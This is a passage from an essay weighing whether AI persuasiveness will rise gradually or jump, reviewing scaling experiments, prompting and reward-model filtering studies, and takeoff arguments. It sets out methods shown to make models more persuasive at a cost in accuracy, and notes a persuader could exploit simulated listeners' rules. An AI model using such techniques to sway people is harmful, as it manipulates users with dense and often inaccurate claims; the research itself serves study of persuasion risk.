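A footnote in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* shows how one slow ingredient can hold back the whole. In its example, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even if the buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Yudkowsky was writing about parts of the brain, but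 the need for evidence from real people may hold back persuasion research in the same way. Automated researchers could write code and design experiments with almost no effort and still have to wait for people to respond.

Pope's other route to a fast takeoff is AI that deliberately seeks out new training data. A popular chatbot, for example, could learn from millions of conversations at once, which would speed up learning about people's immediate reactions. It would help much less with lasting ones, since finding out whether someone still holds an opinion after a month takes a month. Simulated listeners could shorten this delay, but someone would have to check them against real people.

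If automated research sharply speeds up progress in coding and mathematics while persuasive effects in comparable experiments keep rising at their old rate, the spillover argument will be wrong about social skill, though it may still be right about AI in general.

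## The case that social skill will lag or level off

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will overtake humans, but both expect it to happen. Others expect AI's social skill to become superhuman long after its mathematics and programming, because AI systems get too little practice at dealing with people. Still others doubt it will get that far, because people are unpredictable and hard to influence, whoever is talking to them. The lag could end abruptly if someone supplied the missing practice, but better training can't remove a limit that comes from people themselves.

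### Reading about people without practising on them

Language models learn about people mostly by reading, which teaches them to predict what someone will say next but not necessarily how to change it. Similarly, a person could read a thousand transcripts of hostage negotiations and still handle a real one badly. In post-training, developers often ask raters which of two replies they prefer, but this doesn't show whether either reply would have changed the mind of someone who disagreed.

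A model can practise mathematics and code thousands of times overnight, because a computer checks the answers, but a developer who wants the same for persuasion needs a lot of people. Suppose one version of a model is 1 pp more persuasive than another, and people's final opinions vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

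2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 1² ≈ 6,300

people for each version. At nine minutes a conversation, that comes to about 1,900 hours of human time for one comparison. A difference of half a point would take four times as many people, so small improvements are the most expensive to find.

Even then, the developer learns only whether the conversations worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that a final yes or no doesn't show which of the model's messages produced the result, or whether the model was just lucky.

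The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people.

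The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very fast AI progress, quotes this comparison and points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns less than a person does from each hour of experience, and that this could change. This is a good reason to think a lag would be temporary, though we can't tell from it how long the lag would last.

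### Substitutes for human practice

AI companies may also have more conversations to train on than the argument assumes. The AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. Suppose the figure is 300 million, and users say they changed their minds in one of every 100,000 conversations. OpenAI would then get 3,000 examples a day, and in 19 days it would have more than the 56,283 conversations on which Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model.

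Raw chat logs are much worse than an experiment for measuring persuasion, because they have no control group and record what people typed but not what they believed or did afterwards. A company could solve the control problem by giving randomly chosen users different versions of the model. Finding out what users did later is harder, and a company that ran persuasion experiments on its customers would have to justify doing so.

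Practising on other models is cheaper than practising on people. Liu and colleagues built simulated listeners, each with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pushed. After every reply, they asked a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, and rewarded the persuader for any improvement. A small model trained this way won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without those questions and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. Outright refusals were uncommon for every system, and the systems differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision.

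These listeners were language models, and some of their behavior followed rules that the researchers had written. For example, a listener became permanently resistant to any tactic that the persuader repeated more than twice without progress. A persuader could learn to exploit such rules without getting better at persuading people.

Simulated people differ from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and gave the same role to 31 language models. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried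 something else instead of complaining.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users included words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for humans. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which simulated users were too predictable and cooperative. None of this evidence is about persuasion, but excessive cooperation is probably a worse flaw when training a persuader, who most needs practice with people who resist. A simulated listener can also be too difficult. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 did far better with real people than with a bot that volunteered nothing.

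Training on human data doesn't guarantee progress either. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 835 people. Training on persuasive texts made a model more persuasive, but further training on data about which arguments had moved people most produced no measurable gain.

AI might not need the practice, however. General ability may carry over to social skill, so that a model that reasons better is also better at working out what a listener wants. A system could also persuade without much social skill, by knowing more and answering faster than any human, which may be how AI beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If so, a lack of practice could limit how well AI reads and comforts people without limiting its persuasiveness in the same way.

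### What evolution did for persuasion

Evolution has given humans a head start in social skill. Our ancestors lived in groups where good talkers gained allies and mates, and gullible listeners lost food or suffered worse harm. Natural selection would therefore have improved both persuasion and resistance to it over a very long time, with no comparable effect on skill at algebra. If this is right, humans are much better at persuasion than at mathematics, and AI should overtake them in mathematics long before persuasion.

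AI's progress so far can't confirm the evolutionary argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) notes that AI systems have begun to produce new mathematical proofs. The evolutionary argument predicts this, but so does the practice argument, since computers can check proofs.

The AI Futures Project replies that there was no selection pressure to bring humans to the limit of what is possible. Its main example is forecasting, because people on the savanna didn't need the most accurate forecasts possible. That example doesn't transfer well to persuasion, which they plausibly did need. Running is a better comparison. Evolution selected for it too, but human legs limit the fastest runner to about 25 mph, far below the speeds that are physically possible. Human persuasion is similarly limited by a brain that tires, forgets and can follow only one conversation at a time.

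People's defences against persuasion also evolved to deal with other people. When a stranger writes 600 thoughtful words about somebody's problem, the effort is a sign that the stranger cares. A chatbot can write the same reply with almost no effort, but the reader may trust it anyway. I expect the evolutionary argument to hold best for face-to-face conversation at human speed, and less well for a machine that can write to millions of people at once.

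### How much room is there above the best humans?

On some tasks, performance soon reaches a limit that more skill can't raise. A careful child can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligent opponent. Chance can also limit performance, since no forecaster can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of limit "irreducible error" and think humans are already close to it in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

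The careers of famous persuaders offer some support for this view. Many politicians rose to power only once, in one country, so it is hard to tell how much they owed to skill and how much to circumstances. Similarly, some sceptics think that reasonably competent salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. That isn't very reassuring, because AI could do both on an enormous scale.

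The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. It suggests that people would have considered professional pundits the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

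These examples show that people are bad at recognising a ceiling, which weakens the claim that humans are near one in persuasion, but they don't show how much room is left. A protein's shape depends largely on its chemistry, so there was an answer for AlphaFold to find. Whether a voter changes her mind may depend on her mood, her friends and that morning's news. But a persuader can respond to such things as well as try to predict them, for example by coming back the next day if the voter is in a bad mood.

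*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and claims that the prediction about persuasion is already failing. It cites several suicides that people have linked to chatbots and a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most debates when it had personal information about its opponents. The debates don't test the prediction, because participants lose nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a similar objection to tests in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily.

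The deaths are closer to what they had in mind. But a few cases don't show how often chatbots push people towards harm, or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence on the same people. The prediction is still largely untested, and a direct test would be unethical.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much allowance their prediction should make for minor human limitations such as limited patience. This matters because if an AI swindled people more successfully than any human could, but only because it never got tired, they could attribute its advantage to patience and say the prediction had held, even though the victims had still lost their money.

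### Listeners adapt

People who notice they have been fooled warn each other, so a persuasive trick can lose its effect, whereas a software flaw works until somebody fixes it. Some people already ignore any message that looks as if a chatbot wrote it. Rival persuaders and institutions adapt too. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. They think the best defences are email filters, browser protections and security training. A filter that detects suspicious links can work however well an AI has written the message.

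The AI Futures Project replies that ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals but not an intelligence agency, and that a hostile superintelligence would be more like the agency. This reply depends on AI becoming that capable, so it has little bearing on systems only slightly better than today's.

Adaptation doesn't always make people harder to persuade. Someone who has had good advice from an assistant every day for a year may be less guarded with it than on the first day. Adaptation also makes progress harder to measure. If next year's models have the same persuasive effect as this year's, the models may have stopped improving, or they may have improved while listeners became more resistant. Researchers could tell these apart by testing an old model alongside the new one. If the old model's effect has fallen since it was first tested, listeners have become more resistant.

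### One conversation and many years

Even a firm ceiling on what one conversation can do would leave room for much greater influence over time. Suppose that no conversation can shift opinion by more than 8 pp, and that 40% of any shift remains after a month, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. If the shift fades at a steady rate and each conversation adds the full 8 pp, a conversation every month eventually holds opinion at

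8 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 13 pp

above its starting point, measured just after each conversation. With a conversation every week, about 80% of the shift survives until the next one, and the total approaches 39 pp.

Real listeners would probably shift their views less, because arguments lose force with repetition and people can stop listening. But part of a conversation's effect may last much longer than it would if it faded steadily.

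Influence over years also doesn't depend on winning over everybody. Lenin spent years in exile with little success before the First World War gave him an opportunity, and even then most Russians didn't vote for his party. A patient AI system, or a person using one, could back many politicians or causes at once and put more effort behind those doing well. Rivals could do the same, so the outcome would depend partly on how evenly people shared access to such systems, and on how well courts, elections and the press kept working.

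## How persuasion grows with model size and generation

If AI's persuasive skill improves gradually, each tenfold increase in a model's size should add a similar amount to its persuasive effect. If it is nearing a ceiling, each increase should add less than the one before. If it jumps, a model should be far more persuasive than the trend among smaller models predicts. Two large experiments have measured how persuasive effect changes with model size, one using single messages and the other using conversations.

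### Single messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, compared 22 open models, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. These two were then among the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers gave all the open models the same brief training in following instructions, so that they would differ mainly in size. Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, 720 messages in all. The 25,982 participants, all American adults, read an AI's message, a human's message or nothing, then gave their opinion.

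A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points (pp). The effect grew by 1.26 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 pp for every tenfold increase in parameters and 0.9 pp for every doubling. These returns diminish quickly, since going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 pp, but adding another 2.9 pp requires going to 100 billion.

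At the top of the range, extra size made little visible difference. Neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with only 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human messages. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Assuming a trillion or more gave similar results.

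The researchers then asked why larger models did better. They gave each message a task-completion score, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. No other feature they tried, including length, readability and the amount of moral or emotional language, reliably predicted persuasiveness. Once they adjusted for the task-completion score, model size no longer had a significant effect.

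This suggests that larger models were more persuasive mostly because they more reliably did what the researchers asked. The most advanced models already scored three out of three, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon, at about 12 percentage points. They said training a model specifically to persuade might raise that ceiling.

The task-completion result is less certain than the size result. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and any other skill that improves with size could produce the same pattern. A three-point checklist can help explain why a model that writes gibberish fails, but it can't distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one, so it provides little evidence about how much better than competent a message could be.

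The gain in persuasiveness from model size also varied by issue. It was larger for privatising veterans' healthcare, where people were easier to persuade overall, than for affirmative action, where even large models had little effect. A trend measured on one issue may therefore be a poor guide to the trend on another.

### Conversations and the straight line

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the same relationship in conversations with 17 models, using effective compute instead of parameters. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

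On the graph behind this figure, compute runs along a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A straight line on such a graph means that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

gain in pp = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

Ten times more compute adds 1.59 pp, and a hundred times more adds about 3.2 pp. Adding 8 pp would take roughly 100,000 times more compute, which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest models in the study.

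The researchers also fitted the line separately to open models that they had given the same training in conversation, using 100,000 examples, and to models that developers such as OpenAI and xAI had post-trained in their own ways.

| Models | Gain from twice the compute | From 10 times | From 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.5 pp | 1.6 pp | 3.2 pp |
| Same post-training | 0.6 pp | 1.8 pp | 3.7 pp |
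| Developers' own post-training | 0.1 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.6 pp |

The last row could be entirely due to chance, because its 95% interval for a tenfold increase runs from −1.18 to 1.85 pp.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the gradual view well if developers keep increasing compute at a steady rate. If they quadruple it every year, for example, the line for all models rises by about 1 percentage point a year, because the diminishing returns offset the exponential growth in compute. If growth in compute slowed, growth in persuasion from this source would slow too.

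Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a flexible curve that could bend upwards or flatten out, but it was not significantly better than the straight line at predicting results left out of the fitting. In the single-message data, adding squared and cubed terms didn't help either. So neither experiment shows a sudden jump in persuasiveness at a certain model size.

This is evidence that scale alone doesn't regularly produce jumps in persuasion, but only weak evidence against the kind of single leap Yudkowsky expects. The data also can't rule out a gradual change in the trend's slope, because it covers only 17 models and each estimate has some error.

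### Why the two studies sound different

The single-message study predicts an "imminent ceiling", while the conversation study predicts that AI will keep getting more persuasive. Yet both found that persuasiveness rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, that steady climb becomes a curve that soon flattens, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe the same shape.

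Persuasion rises by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters for single messages, and by 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute for conversations with uniformly trained models. These slopes can't be compared directly, because compute also rises with the amount of training text. If a developer uses ten times more parameters and ten times more text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the single-message slope becomes 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If the amount of text stays the same, it remains 2.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may benefit more from scale than single messages do, but these slopes don't settle the question.

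The studies also covered different ranges of model size. The smallest model in the single-message study had 70 million parameters and often wrote incoherent or irrelevant text, whereas the smallest in the conversation study had 500 million. Models become much more persuasive when they learn to write coherently, but that gain happens only once. Including very small models therefore makes the trend line steeper but doesn't help much in predicting how persuasive the next generation will be.

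The difference in task may matter more. Once a model can write 200 sensible words on the right side of an issue, a single message gives it little room to use further ability. In a conversation, it can answer objections and bring in new facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes which led models to make more fact-checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive. A larger model may have more information relevant to a particular objection, so persuasiveness in conversation could keep improving with model size after it has stopped improving in single messages.

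### The developers' own models

Size predicted persuasiveness worst among models post-trained by their developers, which are the models people mostly use. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 used about five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about twelve times as much. The trend line for all models predicts that GPT-4.5 would beat GPT-4o by 1.2 pp and Grok-3 would beat it by 1.7 pp. But both had smaller effects (10.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 pp for Grok-3) than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.8 pp).

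One explanation is that size still helps, but differences in post-training hide the benefit. Another is that the returns fade among the largest models. The first has some support. The uniformly trained group included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and about as much compute as GPT-4o, and a straight line still fit that group adequately. Beyond that scale, nobody has published a comparison in which only size varies.

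A trend would also be harder to detect in the developers' group, because compute varied only about 360-fold within it, compared with about 5,000-fold in the uniformly trained group. The compute figures are rough, too. The one for GPT-4.5 relies on hints from industry insiders that OpenAI used ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. A developer could settle the question by giving several large models of different sizes the same post-training and testing them on the same audience.

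Among uniformly trained models, larger ones also made a higher proportion of accurate claims. But larger or newer models were not always more accurate when the comparison was between the developers' models. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, even though GPT-4.5 was more than two years newer and much larger.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in training data and post-training as well as size. Comparing generations shows the combined effect of these changes, which is what users get, but not which change mattered.

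In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that each generation of the company's Claude models was more persuasive than the one before, an early result suggesting steady growth. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI in legal decisions, cites their work as evidence that model size predicts persuasiveness, but adds that there may be a ceiling.

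Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no growth in persuasiveness between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They combined twelve results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. They measured the AI's advantage over humans in standard deviations of people's responses. This advantage was 0.06 larger for models in the GPT-4 class than for those in the GPT-3 class, a difference that could easily be chance. After they adjusted for the topic and for whether the AI wrote a single message or held a conversation, the advantage was 0.22 larger for the older models.

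If correct, this means that AI became less persuasive between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but Hölbling and colleagues warn that they had too few studies for so many adjustments.

There is little evidence for the reversal. Every GPT-3-class result came from single messages, but only one study had GPT-4 write single messages, and those were stories about health. The only GPT-3 study on health used pro-vaccination messages. The adjusted gap therefore depends mainly on how these two studies compare, and they had different human writers and measured different outcomes. Participants in the vaccination study rated how effective the messages seemed, while those in the other study reported their support for a policy or their intention to act.

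Hölbling and colleagues also added the results one year at a time. AI was slightly less persuasive than humans in the early studies, and the combined estimate moved to about level as newer ones were added. This shift may not reflect better models, because the newer studies also used more conversations and sometimes personalised the arguments. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence for either growth or decline. Its search ended in May 2025, so it doesn't cover later studies.

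### The models of 2025

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025 they tested one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on two issues, the American minimum wage and college tuition fees for illegal immigrants. In November they tested newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and tested xAI's Grok 4 again.

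Their main measure was the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, so the numbers aren't comparable with the average shifts in opinion above. The two experiments also aren't directly comparable with each other, because the AI argued for one fixed side of each issue in August, whatever the participant thought, but always argued against the participant's existing view in November.

Grok 4 was tested both times, so we can use it as a baseline and measure how far ahead of it each company's model was. The August figures below are averages across the two issues, and the November figures use the researchers' combined estimates.

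| Company | August model | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 points | Gemini 3 | 2.9 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −0.4 points | GPT-5 | 3.8 points |

All three leads grew, as expected if newer models are more persuasive. But given the standard errors, chance alone could easily change each lead by 2 points or more. The change of audience may also have widened the leads, since people who disagree with the AI can shift further toward its position. And Google's comparison is between a model from its smaller, cheaper Flash line and a full-sized one. The table suggests growth of a few points in a generation, with no sign of a leap.

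Meanwhile, other abilities were improving quickly. Chen and colleagues note that between June 2024 and December 2025, the best models' accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 41%. They conclude that recent gains in general ability have substantially increased AI's political persuasiveness. Their best evidence is that all the models they tested in August were more persuasive than a human campaign advertisement. On immigration, for example, the models averaged 20.3 points and the advertisement 13.5. An earlier study of an older Claude model had found no clear difference between AI and advertisements.

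Grok 4 doesn't fit that conclusion well. According to xAI, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in November and came last or next to last on both issues in August. General ability may well raise persuasiveness over several generations, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two current models will be more persuasive.

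### Models from 2026

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared human experts with six AI persuaders, ranging from GPT-4o to newer models such as GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the two strongest. Opus 4.1 came out in 2025, so an older Claude was ahead of newer models from OpenAI and xAI. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the developer seems to matter at least as much as the release date.

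The AI models in this study had an average effect of about 13 pp when prompted to argue using facts. In the 2025 study, models with a similar prompt averaged 10.6 pp. If the two results are comparable, this is a gain of more than 2 pp in about a year, somewhat faster than the 1 pp a year that compute alone might add.

But the two averages cover different mixtures of models, and the earlier one includes small open models that nobody would choose for a campaign. The conversations in the later study were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine. And human debaters chose the later study's ten issues because they expected to argue them persuasively, so those issues may have been easier for AI too.

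Both studies tested GPT-4o, so it could serve as a fixed point, as Grok 4 does above, if researchers compare the same version. If its effect was also higher in the later study, the issues and the longer conversations explain some of the increase. If its effect stayed the same while the average rose, the newer models are probably more persuasive.

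## How much post-training and prompting add

Persuasiveness rises slowly as models get larger, by about 1.6 percentage points (pp) for each tenfold increase in compute. Developers might get a jump in persuasiveness without waiting for a larger model if they find a much better way to train or prompt one they already have.

Even a change of format makes a large difference. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with a model and others read a 200-word message from it. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Getting the same gains from scale would take roughly 70 and 180 times more compute, respectively.

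### Choosing the best of a dozen drafts

The researchers then tried to make the conversations themselves more persuasive. Their most successful method used a reward model to pick the best of several drafts of each reply, 12 in one experiment and 20 in a later one. They built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of GPT-4o's attempts to persuade people, to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

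This method filters what the persuading model writes without changing the model itself. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They tested filtering, imitation, both and neither on two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Filtering with a reward model added 2.32 percentage points on average. Imitating successful conversations added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. There was no sign that the two methods worked better together than separately. Imitation may have added less because some conversations succeed only because the listener was easy to persuade, and copying those teaches a model little. The reward model was also trained on failures, so it could learn how they differed from the successes.

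Filtering raised the 8-billion-parameter model's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scaling trend for uniformly trained models predicts a similar gain, 3.1 percentage points, from moving to the 405-billion-parameter model, which used fifty times as much compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right, but their small model relied on a version of GPT-4o as its reward model and on training data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

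The method did much less for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already post-trained. It changed their effect by −0.08 pp in one experiment and +0.80 pp in the next, for a weighted average of +0.63 pp. The later experiment used the best of 20 drafts rather than 12, but that can't explain much of the improvement. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 20 beats the average by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the best of 12.

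The open models, which had only had generic training in conversation, gained almost four times as much as the finished products. This fits Christiano's argument that easy gains don't stay unused for long in products that companies compete to improve. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the finished products may have gained less because they write more consistent drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose from. If so, a method that produced more varied drafts might still find large gains. They also think their result is a lower bound, because the reward model only compared drafts written under the same instructions and so could never, for example, replace a story with a list of facts.

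### Asking for facts

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight prompts. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while others asked for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

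The best prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.60 pp, 27% higher than the basic prompt's 8.34 pp. The next best prompt added 1.37 pp. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

One of the eight prompts described all the strategies and let the model use any of them. This is close to a test of whether mastering every persuasive style gives an AI a large advantage. The model did worse with this prompt than with the one that had it give everyone facts. Having every style available wasn't enough to produce an advantage, though a future model might be better at matching the style to the listener.

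Information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, seems to explain much of the prompt's success. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

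The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. Filtering added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model probably also selected better arguments or better phrasing.

A prompt that makes AI better at changing opinions may not make it better at changing behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Prompts that emphasized information had relatively larger effects on attitudes but not on actions, and effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on actions. A new prompt could therefore cause a jump in measured opinion change without a jump in signatures, or the reverse.

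### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Filtering with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but did not measurably increase persuasion.

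The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is clearest when all the methods are combined. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, prompt and training would persuade best. Conversations using those combinations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims each, compared with 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

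However, false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points and it became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run it, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material.

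Listeners do little to discourage inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) in their 2026 experiments between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

If the errors occur because models run out of facts, the trade-off between density and accuracy may weaken as models learn more facts or get better at looking things up. A developer could then keep the same density of claims without the errors. But a developer who cares only about persuasion has little reason to wait, since the errors barely make the model less persuasive.

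### Did GPT-4o jump?

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's own post-training produced a larger gain than any post-training by the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believe are equal in scale. In a head-to-head test, the later version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive, a larger gain than the scaling trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

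Researchers outside OpenAI can't see what the company changed, and it may not have been trying to improve persuasion. The later version's advantage was largest when the prompt asked for facts, so training the model to give more informative answers might have made it more persuasive as a side effect. That would fit Christiano's point that features nobody is optimising can change quickly.

To judge whether this counts as a discontinuity, we have to convert it to years. Suppose that developers increase compute fivefold every year. Since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, the calculation is

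years of scaling = 3.50 ÷ (gain per tenfold increase in compute × 0.70)

The next step in AI Impacts' method is to subtract the time that actually passed, about 0.6 years. The result depends heavily on which group of models is used to calculate the trend.

| Trend taken from | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Gain per year | Years of scaling | Size of discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 pp | 1.11 pp | 3.1 | 2.5 years |
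| Uniformly trained models | 1.83 pp | 1.28 pp | 2.7 | 2.1 years |
| Developers' own models | 0.32 pp | 0.22 pp | 15.6 | 15.0 years |

A moderate discontinuity requires a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The same 3.50 pp equals well under ten years of progress on the first two trends and well over ten on the last. It counts as a moderate discontinuity only if the trend's slope is below about 0.47 pp.

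The developers' trend is the least certain and could be entirely due to chance, though it seems the natural choice because GPT-4o is a developer's model. At the top of the trend's 95% interval, 1.85 pp, scaling would produce a gain of 3.50 pp in less than three years, but at zero or below it never would. The trend also includes the March version of GPT-4o, which beat larger models and so probably flattened the line, making its own jump look bigger.

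Both conversions estimate how long scale alone would have taken to produce the gain, which isn't quite the right measure because earlier models improved through post-training too. If that also made them more persuasive, persuasiveness was rising faster than the rate used in the table, and the jump was smaller. A proper conversion would need a record of the most persuasive system at each date, and nobody has one.

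The August version may also be the wrong starting point, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about a month before the March version. Compared with the control group, the August version had an effect of 8.6 pp, GPT-4.5 10.5 pp and the March version 11.8 pp. (The two versions of GPT-4o differ by slightly less on this measure than in the head-to-head test.) Even on the developers' trend, the step from the August version to GPT-4.5 is a discontinuity of about eight years, and the step from GPT-4.5 to the March version is one of between five and six years, so both are below ten years.

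The evidence doesn't establish a discontinuity, but it does show how forecasting persuasion from compute alone can fail. The persuasive effect rose by more than a third between the two versions of GPT-4o, in under eight months, while a forecast based only on compute would have predicted no change.

The average gains described above from changing the prompt, training or format were all below 4 pp. A clear discontinuity would have to be much larger. On the trend for all models, a moderate discontinuity within a single year would require a gain of about 12 pp, which would nearly double the average effect of roughly 13 pp in the 2026 experiments.

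### Practice on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding it when it succeeds, whereas filtering can only choose among replies the model would already write. Over many rounds, the model might develop tactics that would never have appeared among a dozen drafts. This makes reinforcement learning a good candidate for producing a jump, if any kind of post-training does. But it needs a great many conversations, and researchers have mostly used other language models as the listeners.

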